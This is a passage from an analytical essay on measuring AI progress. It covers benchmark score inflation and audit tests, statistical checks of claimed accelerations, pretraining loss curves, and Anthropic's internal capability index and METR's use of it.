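An audit stops detecting inflated scores once developers prepare for it. In the example, suppose practice on similar tasks adds another 9 points to the newer models' audit scores. The audit gain is now from 30% to 48%, or 2.0 standard deviations, and the share becomes 100%. The audit no longer shows the inflation in the index, although the models have no more general ability than before. A low share is therefore a warning, but a high share is reassuring only if developers could not prepare for the audit.

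Koretz explained in Education Week (2008) that teachers can inflate scores only if the content, format, style or scoring of the coming test is somewhat predictable. Matching a test closely to the curriculum doesn't prevent inflation and can make it worse. NAEP scores are hard to inflate because each student answers only part of a large pool of questions and NAEP publishes no results for individual schools.

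AI benchmarks rarely stay hard to prepare for. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's checks had found much less contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. But both benchmarks take their tasks from past changes to software projects and grade solutions with automatic tests, so training for one also prepares a model for the other. Scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

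OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Human reviewers had marked 249 tasks as broken. A model that passes 80.3% of the benchmark must pass at least about 105 of these, even if it passes every other task. For only about 69 of the broken tasks, the fault reviewers chose most often was tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. At least 36 passes must therefore be on tasks that reviewers considered broken mainly for other reasons, such as hidden requirements. The models may have guessed the requirements or learned the habits of such projects, or the reviewers may have been too strict. OpenAI does not blame contamination, and the scores alone cannot show which explanation is right.

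Private questions make tests harder to prepare for. Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private material in its index in September 2026. It gave preventing gaming as a reason and said the share would rise further in version 5. The private material includes AA-Briefcase, a set of multi-week office projects with thousands of files, and the solutions to CritPt, a physics test.

Developers can still build their own office projects in the style that Artificial Analysis describes, and they have a strong incentive to do so because the private tests count towards a well-known ranking. Even so, an evaluator could use the private part of the index as a rough audit of the public part. If the same models improved much faster on the public part, that would be a reason to suspect inflation, though the two parts also differ in content. A better audit test would stay outside the index, change its format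 from time to time and publish few scores.

### When practice produces real ability

Defenders of benchmark training can reply that people learn by practising. Students who practise fractions for a state test may come to understand fractions, and Kentucky's teachers reported broad changes in their teaching as well as narrow test preparation. A model trained on thousands of software repairs may also become a better programmer, and it would be odd to discount that skill just because a developer taught it deliberately.

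The reply is right about the practised skill, but people use a capability index to draw conclusions about much more than that skill. Koretz argues that scores can be inflated even if everything on a test is worth learning, because teachers may neglect other material that matters for the conclusions people draw from the scores. Similarly, a developer that uses most of its training budget on tasks resembling benchmarks might raise its index value without improving much at anything else. The disagreement is therefore about how far the gains extend beyond the practised tasks, which evaluators can test.

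For software repair, they could compare a model before and after the training on tests that are increasingly unlike the benchmark.

| Tests, from most to least similar | Likely explanation if the gain stops here |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own tasks | The model memorised answers |
| New tasks from the same projects | It learned the habits of those projects |
| Tasks from other projects and languages | It learned this format of task |
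| Software work with another format and grading | It became a better programmer, but not more capable in general |

A gain that also appears in unrelated work, such as legal research, is good evidence of general improvement. SWE-bench Pro covers only part of the range from similar to unrelated work. As CAIS notes, it adds Go, TypeScript and JavaScript to the Python of SWE-bench Verified, but the format is much the same.

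Tasks written after a model's training data ends are useful for the second row, since the model cannot have memorised them. The evaluator needs to check that the new tasks are not simply harder than the old ones, for example by testing an older model that had seen neither set. Suppose the older model scores 40% on both sets, while the newer model scores 70% on the old tasks and 55% on the new ones. Then 15 of the 30 points gained on the old tasks do not carry over to the new ones.

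The most convincing evidence would be an experiment in which a developer trains two copies of a model, only one of them on benchmark-like tasks, and compares them on tests that neither copy was trained for. The extra training has produced real ability if it raises scores on those tests about as much as on the benchmark, and the gain is inflation if only the benchmark score rises. Outsiders cannot run this experiment on the leading proprietary models, so they have to rely on results like those of Claude Opus 5, which improved far less on the private Witness games than on ARC-AGI-3. That pattern fits a mixture of real ability and inflation, which would appear in an index as an audit share between 0% and 100%.

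## Testing a claim that progress has sped up

People usually claim an acceleration because the line on a chart gets steeper. Faster progress can steepen the line, but so can a stretched scale, a new mix of tests or better preparation for them. Evaluators can tell these causes apart to some extent by checking whether the line still gets steeper when they change the tests, the models or the shape of the fitted trend.

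### Scoring old and new models on the same tests

The most direct check is to run old and new models on one fixed set of tests, with the same software and the same limit on reasoning. A change in the slope then can't come from adding new tests.

A benchmark can test for an acceleration only if its range covers enough progress before and after the change. In the ECI equation, a benchmark's expected score rises from 10% to 90% over 2 × ln 9 / α, or 4.39 / α, index points. That is 21 points for ARC-AGI, with its slope of 0.21, and 55 for WeirdML, with its slope of 0.08. If someone claims that the frontier rose by 8 points a year before some date and by 15 a year after it, one year on each side of the date covers 23 points. This is slightly more than ARC-AGI can span even if its difficulty is ideal, but well within WeirdML's range. A benchmark steep enough to separate similar models will often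 have too narrow a range to test for an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) identifies the shortage of benchmarks that span enough model releases as the limiting factor in its own analysis.

Several benchmarks, from easy to hard, cover a wider range of capability than a single one. The evaluator then uses the easy benchmarks to place older models and the hard ones to place newer models, so the comparison still depends on how the benchmarks are linked. But if the evaluator runs every model on every benchmark, at least no scores are missing, and developers' choices about which results to publish don't affect the comparison.

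### Leaving benchmarks out

An evaluator should also refit the index without each benchmark in turn, and then without each group of related benchmarks. In an invented example, the results might be:

| Left out | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0 | 15.0 | 1.9 |
| One mathematics benchmark | 8.2 | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| All mathematics benchmarks | 8.9 | 15.1 | 1.7 |
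| All coding benchmarks | 11.5 | 14.9 | 1.3 |

Removing any single benchmark changes the estimated acceleration little, but removing all the coding tests eliminates most of it. It would therefore be more accurate to claim only that progress in coding has sped up.

In the example the later rate hardly changes, as one should expect on the ECI scale, because Epoch AI fixes the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 20 points. That is 17.7 points a year whichever benchmarks are in the fit. If leaving out a benchmark changes the size of a unit in one part of the scale relative to another, most of the change will appear in the earlier rate. The evaluator therefore needs to compare the ratio of the two rates across fits, not just check that the later rate is stable.

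Stable rankings aren't enough to show that progress has sped up either. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) dropped the benchmarks flagged for contamination from the AI price index. The rankings stayed almost the same, but the measured fall in prices, 0.73 log points a year, changed by two-thirds.

### Whether a test works the same way for early and late models

The ECI fit assumes that each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope for all models. Psychologists call this kind of assumption measurement invariance. It holds if test-takers of equal ability have the same expected score regardless of their group. The groups that matter here are early and late models.

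To test it, the evaluator

1. estimates difficulties and slopes from early models only, and again from late models only;
2. puts the two sets of estimates on one scale with the help of benchmarks that seem stable;
3. compares the two difficulties and the two slopes of every other benchmark.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 among early models and 142 among late ones, with standard errors of 2 and 3. The difference is 8 points, with a standard error of √(2² + 3²), or 3.6, so the benchmark seems to have become easier by 2.2 standard errors. This is weak evidence at best, since about two benchmarks out of 40 would exceed the usual threshold of 1.96 by chance.

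If the shift is real, it can cause a large error in measured progress. Suppose the joint fit gives the benchmark a difficulty of 146. An early model with a capability of 150 and a late model with a capability of 142 would both score 50%, so the fit would put both at 146. Based on this benchmark alone, the index would overstate the progress between the two models by 8 points.

Leaked questions or training on similar tasks could cause such a shift, but it may also have an innocent cause. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, gain more on multi-step problems than on plain recall, so the relative order of the two kinds of test should change somewhat. Whatever the cause, an analyst can give the benchmark separate values for early and late models, refit, and check whether the slope ratio still holds.

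Like the residuals, this test can't detect a change that affects all benchmarks equally. It also needs informative scores from both groups, but early models score close to zero on the hardest benchmarks, which determine where the newest models fall on the index.

### A bend or a one-time jump

A steeper line can mean that progress now runs at a higher rate, or that it made one leap and then went on as before. With *b* for the old rate and *T* for the date of the change, the two possibilities are

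bend: capability = a + b × t + c × (t − T) after T

jump: capability = a + b × t + J after T

A one-time jump of 6 points on a trend of 10 points a year puts models permanently about seven months ahead of that trend, whereas a lasting increase in the yearly rate gives them a lead that keeps growing.

Soon after the change they are hard to tell apart. If an evaluator compares the average rate since the last model before the jump with the old rate, the ratio is

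1 + J / (b × time since that model)

In the example, the ratio is 2.2 after six months, 1.6 after a year and 1.3 after two years. A ratio that shrinks as new models come out therefore suggests a jump, while a steady ratio suggests a bend.

The choice of break date has a similar effect. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Anthropic's internal index gave a slope ratio of 1.86 or 4.28 when Claude Mythos Preview came out, depending on which of two earlier models marked the break. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the results for Anthropic's public models alone could still be read as a single step at Mythos Preview, and that only adding later internal models makes this reading untenable.

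### Counting false alarms

Noise will sometimes bend a trend that is really straight. To find out how often, the evaluator can simulate a world of steady progress:

1. fit one straight line to the real capabilities and note how far models scatter around it;
2. give each model a simulated capability on that line, plus scatter, at its real release date;
3. generate scores from these capabilities, for the same models and benchmarks that have real scores;
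4. refit the index, look for a break exactly as in the real analysis, and record the slope ratio;
5. repeat a thousand times and count how often the ratio is at least as large as the real one.

The fourth step has to include the search for a break date. If someone tries ten dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 40%, though it is lower in practice because neighbouring dates give similar results. The simulation should also give models from the same developer some shared scatter, or it will make the trend look more certain than it is.

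Noise is a more serious problem when the slope is estimated from few models over a short period, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose record-setting models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With ten models spread evenly over two years, the standard error of the slope is about 0.7 points a year, so noise is very unlikely to explain a rise in the slope from 8 to 15. With four models over six months, the standard error is 4.0, and noise could easily explain a rise from 14 to 20. Claims about the last half-year are therefore much less certain than claims about 2024.

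Checking for the opposite error, missing a real acceleration, requires a different simulation. Ho and colleagues ran one in the Rosetta Stone paper, testing their method on artificial data with known accelerations. Such a test shows what the method can detect under the simulation's assumptions. If the artificial scores follow the same logistic equation that the method fits, the test can't show how the method performs when real benchmark scores don't follow that equation.

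### The acceleration of 2024

The best-documented acceleration is in the ECI. Epoch AI found that the frontier's growth rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. When it divided the data by type of model instead of by date, it found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. The two analyses give similar ratios, 1.9 and 2.3, but the second allows reasoning models to start from a higher level, so it can represent a sudden jump in scores as well as faster growth. In February 2025, for instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.6 with reasoning, while GPT-4.5 scored 137.2 without it.

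The ratio depends heavily on where the "before" period starts. In Epoch AI's table of models up to December 2025, the record rose from 109.0 (GLaM, December 2021) to 127.3 (GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024), or 7.9 points a year. Starting from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 gives 4.2 points a year. From April 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the record rose by 16.6 points a year, which is 2.1 times the first rate and 4.0 times the second. These rates use only the end points, and GLaM's value is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 89 to 116. Progress sped up with either starting point, but the size of the speedup is far less certain than a figure like 1.9 suggests.

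Epoch AI ran a more systematic test in April 2026, fitting eight curves to each of four capability measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML. The curves included a straight line, a line with one break, an exponential, a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

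A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler one, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, it first fitted them to models released up to about June 2024 and predicted the later ones. It then added one model at a time, refitting the curves and making new predictions, until it reached the end of the data. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the next six months. Epoch AI also repeated the analysis on four versions of the data. One version spread each gain evenly over the days between two record-setting models, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

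On three of the four measures, progress had sped up rather than following a straight line. The two-line curve predicted best across those three. In it, reasoning models make a one-off jump and then improve roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate.

The exception was WeirdML, on which a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that this is due to the benchmark's set-up, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. The data also cover only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, which makes a bend hard to detect. The exception still deserves some weight, because WeirdML comes closest of the four to one fixed set of tests with a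 wide range.

Splitting the trend by developer provides another test of the claim. nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier, and that Anthropic's trend did not accelerate until late 2025. Epoch AI's table supports the first point. OpenAI's best model gained 2.2 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and 17.5 points a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Anthropic's gained 11.6 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus and 13.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5, although the value for Claude 2 is imprecise.

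Comparing developers helps test for a stretched scale. If ECI points became easier to gain above about 130, every developer's trend should steepen as it passes that level. Anthropic's models also passed it in mid-2024, but their trend hardly changed. A change in how OpenAI trained its models explains the difference better than a fault in the scale. OpenAI's new methods may still have helped more on the benchmarks than on other work.

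### Whether the time horizon confirms it

Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, also sped up in 2024. Epoch AI puts the acceleration at 40% and dates it to October, six months after the break in the ECI.

If five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon at every level, both measures would show the same proportional acceleration. A rise from 8 to 15 points a year would mean a rise from 1.6 to 3.0 doublings a year, but a 40% acceleration in the horizon from the same start gives only 2.2. The horizon data therefore support the direction of the change, but they suggest that it was smaller than the ECI indicates or that the number of ECI points per doubling is not constant.

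The agreement does count against one explanation, that the ECI's apparent speed-up comes from mistakes in the slopes of its newer benchmarks. Such mistakes would not affect the horizon, because its unit is based on people's working time, whereas the ECI's comes from fitted logistic curves.

But the horizon is also distorted. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons were mostly within the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and for much of 2024, so the chart overstates progress before the break. Correcting for this would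 make the acceleration larger than 40% and bring it closer to the ECI's.

Errors in the human times seem less important for the rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remained untested. Stronger people finish sooner, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and recent progress look slower.

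A more basic objection is that the ECI and the time horizon may share an artefact. Benchmark makers tend to choose tasks that current models fail but that seem within reach, and developers train their models for the tests that attract attention. If developers got better at this in 2024, both measures would show faster progress without a matching change in general capability. The two measures also cover many of the same models, consist largely of tasks that a computer can mark, and let models reason at length.

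The mathematics index adds little independent evidence, because Epoch AI built it partly from benchmarks that are also in the ECI and used the same kind of equation. The finding in "three of four measures" is therefore closer to two pieces of evidence than three.

Defenders of the ECI's bend can answer that the change in training is well known and worked as intended. In 2024, developers began to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, on a much larger scale for problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI accepts that this limits the finding, since the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. The most defensible conclusion is that AI began to improve faster in 2024 at work that a computer can mark. Agreement between the ECI and the horizon is weak evidence about progress in work such as legal advice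 or management. Testing for a speed-up there would require a measure of work that people have to judge, with results from both before and after 2024.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Evaluators can also check whether pretraining loss, which falls as base models get better at predicting text, has started falling faster. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures on November 22, 2026 and argued that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure. He uses the term perplexity, and loss is the logarithm of perplexity. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the figures fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8.

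METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected lines to these figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. All the values come from the same held-out text, taken from OpenAI's own code, so a change of tests can't explain a bend. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since widened the estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

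As with the ECI, the size of the speed-up depends heavily on the earlier period used for comparison. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Epoch AI dates a year apart. It then hardly moved for over a year, and GPT-4o's loss was still about 0.904. The pace since February 2026 is only about twice as fast as in the year before GPT-4.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no change in the pace of research. OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, on this account, and then applied two years of accumulated improvements at once. Suppose research makes it possible to lower loss by 0.05 a year, but a developer applies none of it for two years and then all of it within the next six months. Loss will be flat for two years and then fall by 0.125 in half a year, a rate of 0.25 a year, although research never sped up. Afterwards the rate should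 return to 0.05. This is the jump from the earlier comparison in another form, and later models will again help to decide.

Anthropic's loss curve provides a partial check. Kaplan (2026) published it on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to Pachocki. It starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Techkoll reports that METR reads Anthropic's loss as also falling faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. OpenAI's flat period fits gw's account of why its curve bends so sharply. But Anthropic had no such pause and seems to have sped up too,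 so the backlog probably isn't the whole explanation.

### What loss leaves out

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports three drawbacks that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, sees in basing limits on loss. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the measured loss by how they set up training and format the evaluation. And a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

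The first drawback matters most for measuring progress, and Kaplan's comparison shows how large it is. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the capability index, which oaoage labels AECI. OpenAI's models diverge even more:

| Model | Loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
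| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o scores 22 points below o3 with practically the same loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Loss therefore couldn't have confirmed the 2024 acceleration even if it was entirely real, so the flatness of loss in those years is no evidence against the acceleration.

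In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in open-weight reasoning models is not reflected in loss. With the base model's loss held constant, the models' ECI still rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether loss was measured on code, web text or other material. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading proprietary models.

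*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates the second drawback with a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would be a poor guide to its ability. The paper also lists problems that Pachocki concedes, including that nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach. The size of a gain depends on that floor. A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 37% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.5, but 71% if it is 0.7.

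The same fall in loss also doesn't always correspond to the same gain in capability. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the ECI rose by 7.2 points while loss fell by 0.08. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, two non-reasoning models, the index in Kaplan's comparison rose by 10 points while loss fell by only 0.028. A fall in loss of 0.156 a year would correspond to 14 points a year at the first pair's ratio, which is no more than the ECI's trend since 2024, and to 56 points a year at the second pair's.

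### Why the indices did not bend with the loss

METR has its own index, the METR Capability Index (MCI). Kinniment and colleagues used it in the capability update of November 20, 2026, which draws on METR's evaluations of public models. METR wrote on December 5 that neither the MCI nor the ECI shows a break in early 2026 matching the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll reports METR's proposed explanation, which comes from a research note that METR has reviewed less thoroughly than its reports.

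METR suggests that models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use many tokens to work towards an answer. Improving the second ability can raise benchmark scores while barely changing loss. The balance between the two has varied over time among OpenAI's models, and both indices let models use as many output tokens as works best for them.

Suppose the index rose by 14 points in 2025, with 2 points from better prediction and 12 from better use of tokens. If prediction contributed 9 points in 2026 and token use contributed 5, progress in prediction would be 4.5 times as fast, but the index would still rise by 14 points. This scenario is a weak objection because it requires the slowdown in one factor to cancel the acceleration in the other almost exactly.

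A less demanding explanation is that the indices have only a few record-setting models since February 2026, so noise could hide a moderate bend. Another is that a given fall in loss may now be worth fewer index points, as the two exchange rates suggest. A large bend would be harder to miss. If pretraining had supplied the other 48% of the frontier's gains, as in Ivanov's open-weight models, and had become seven times as fast at an unchanged exchange rate, the ECI would be rising 3.9 times as fast as before.

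Evaluators could test METR's explanation by rescoring old and new models with a strict limit on output tokens. If better prediction has driven recent progress, an index built from those scores should start rising faster in early 2026, even though the ordinary index does not.

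## A case: Anthropic's internal index and METR's use of it

The AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, draws on test results that only the company can see in full. Anthropic cites the index when judging whether AI is dramatically speeding up the company's own research. METR also relied on it in November 2026 in concluding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

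### How Anthropic builds the index

According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, the AECI is fitted to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so a small error in the link could stretch or compress the part of the scale that covers the newest Claude models, and AECI values aren't directly comparable with the public ECI. Anthropic changed the wording of its Claude Mythos Preview system card a day after publication to distinguish the two indices.

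The AECI scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI, points out that Anthropic's first chart mistakenly set the updated version of that model to 130 instead, and that Anthropic fixed this in its next system card. Kaplan's later figures put the updated version, nicknamed Claude 3.6 Sonnet, at 133, so the values on the first chart were probably about 3 points too low. This doesn't affect slopes, but comparing a value from the first chart with a later one would overstate progress by about 3 points, or more than two months' worth at the rate Anthropic had measured up to then.

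Anthropic's 95% intervals come from fitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These intervals are probably too narrow, because any two of the subsets share most of their benchmarks. For a plain average over n benchmarks, with variance σ² between benchmarks, the variance across the subsets is

(σ² / 0.8n) × (1 − 0.8) = σ² / 4n

If Anthropic could draw n new benchmarks each time, the variance would be σ² / n, four times as large, and the intervals would be twice as wide. The AECI isn't a plain average, so the factor of two is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the true uncertainty is at least as wide as the published intervals.

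### What the slope ratio is for

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dealing with catastrophic risks, has a threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has undergone a "dramatic acceleration", probably because AI is automating the research. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

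The AECI slope ratio is one piece of evidence on whether the pace has doubled. Anthropic also uses internal measures of how much AI speeds up its staff, most of which it doesn't publish. The slope ratio doesn't show what caused an acceleration, and it has to be fairly accurate to be useful here, because true ratios of 1.5 and 2 would lead to different decisions.

### The system cards of 2026

Until April 2026, the AECI of Anthropic's best models had risen in nearly a straight line. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, was well above that line. As *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports, Anthropic calculated the change in slope with two different break points:

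| Break at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier rate is almost the same in both rows. The later rate is more than twice as high in the second row because that row places the same increase within the two months after Opus 4.6.

The size of the jump is more informative than either ratio. The essay estimates values of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview from Anthropic's chart, a gain of 8 points in 61 days. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, the gain would have been 2.6 points. Mythos Preview was about 5.4 points above that trend, which is four months of progress at the earlier rate. The fitted slope of 67.4 points a year implies a larger gain of 11.3 points over the same period, which would put the model six or seven months ahead. The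 two gains may differ because the chart readings are off or because the fitted line doesn't pass through the value for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from AI, but Anthropic withheld the details. If that attribution is correct, even a slope ratio of 4.28 would not have met the threshold.

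Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and was back on the old trend, as was Opus 4.8 in May. A commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic had moved to a larger model size with Mythos, which would produce a one-time gain while the smaller Opus models stayed on the old trend. The value for Opus 4.8 is less certain than earlier ones because, according to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, Anthropic calculated it from 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for previous launches. If all the evaluations were equally informative, its error would be about 1.5 times as large.

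In July, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 an AECI of 162.1, nominally its highest so far, but the difference from Claude Mythos 5's 161.3 was far too small to be statistically meaningful. Anthropic calculates the slope ratio from frontier models only and plotted Opus 5 as a non-frontier model, so the ratio stayed the same. Including Opus 5 would probably have lowered the ratio, because the model came out weeks after Mythos 5 and scored almost the same. Excluding it is defensible, but the slope ratio therefore depends on a judgement about which models count as frontier.

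On September 1, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic refits the whole index for each system card, and the older models' scores changed noticeably.

| Model | July fit | September fit | 95% interval in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
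| Claude Mythos 5.1 | | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

In the September fit, Mythos 5.1 is 2.5 points above Mythos 5, but comparing Mythos 5.1's September value with Mythos 5's July value gives a gain of only 0.7. The number of benchmarks behind the values also rose between the two fits, from 67 to 97 for Mythos 5 and from 40 to 64 for Opus 5.

Anthropic's index value for Mythos 5.1 is based on 46 benchmarks. For a separate evaluation before the release, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks for Mythos 5.1 and other Anthropic models. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as saturation or incomplete runs, but outsiders can't check how Anthropic chose the 46.

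Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward", and that progress had since returned to its old pace. The point estimates are consistent with this. Mythos 5 came out in June, two to three months before Mythos 5.1. The gain over that period should have been 2.6 to 3.9 points at the old rate of 15.5 points a year, or 4.8 to 7.2 at 28.8 points a year. The actual gain was 2.5, which is closer to the old rate. However, the interval for Mythos 5.1 alone is almost 11 points wide, extending 7.0 points above the estimate but only 3.8 below it. One would expect this asymmetry if few of the tests are hard enough to show the limit of the model's ability.

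Anthropic's estimates rose again within weeks. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September gave a speedup of at least 1.5, and the card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. The newest card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which were released on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic again decided that its models had not crossed the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz disputes this decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) because METR had published its estimate of the acceleration only days before.

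### The 87-hour forecast

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also used the AECI to predict METR's time horizon for Mythos Preview. The calculation has three steps:

1. Progress was 4.28 times as fast as before for two months, which equals about 8.6 months of ordinary progress.
2. The time horizon had been doubling about every three months, so 8.6 months correspond to 2.86 doublings.
3. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and 12 × 2^2.86 is 87 hours.

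METR later estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The forecast was above the upper end of that interval.

That is a poor result for the forecast, but it doesn't count for much against the AECI, because most of the excess comes from the conversion. If one starts instead from the 8 points on the chart and uses Epoch AI's rough figure of five points per doubling, the gain is 1.6 doublings and the forecast is 36 hours. The statistical consultant fitted a line relating the AECI to the logarithm of the horizon for earlier models and predicted 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview and 18.8 for Opus 4.7. Both of these lower forecasts for Mythos Preview fall inside METR's interval. (The consultant's line had an R² above 0.99, though much of that comes from the shared upward trend.)

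The lower forecasts don't confirm the jump either. If Mythos Preview had stayed on the old trend, its horizon should have been about 12 × 2^(2/3), or 19 hours, which is also inside the interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans 2.7 doublings, or about 13 index points at five points per doubling, which is probably more than the whole gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

METR could not have measured 87 hours reliably in any case, because the longest task in its suite takes people 30 hours and very few take more than 16. The consultant therefore also predicted the length of task that the models would complete 80% of the time. The prediction for Mythos Preview was 5.5 hours, well within the range of METR's tasks. This makes the 80% horizon a better test of the AECI, though one model's result would still leave a lot of uncertainty.

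### METR's assessment

METR published its findings on November 5, 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

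The AECI is the main public support for the doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says it is the measurement METR reports and that a wide range of other evidence is redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version. METR's chart includes unreleased models, which Mowshowitz says raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

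Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the data include models from other developers. The drop is probably because OpenAI's models were improving quickly in 2024 and 2025, which raises the earlier rate and lowers the ratio. Both figures can be right, since one describes Anthropic and the other a wider group of developers. But a company that starts behind its competitors can improve quickly just by catching up, so the Anthropic-only figure may overstate how much progress at the frontier has sped up.

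All these variations rely on benchmark scores of much the same kind, so they can't rule out score inflation across the whole set.

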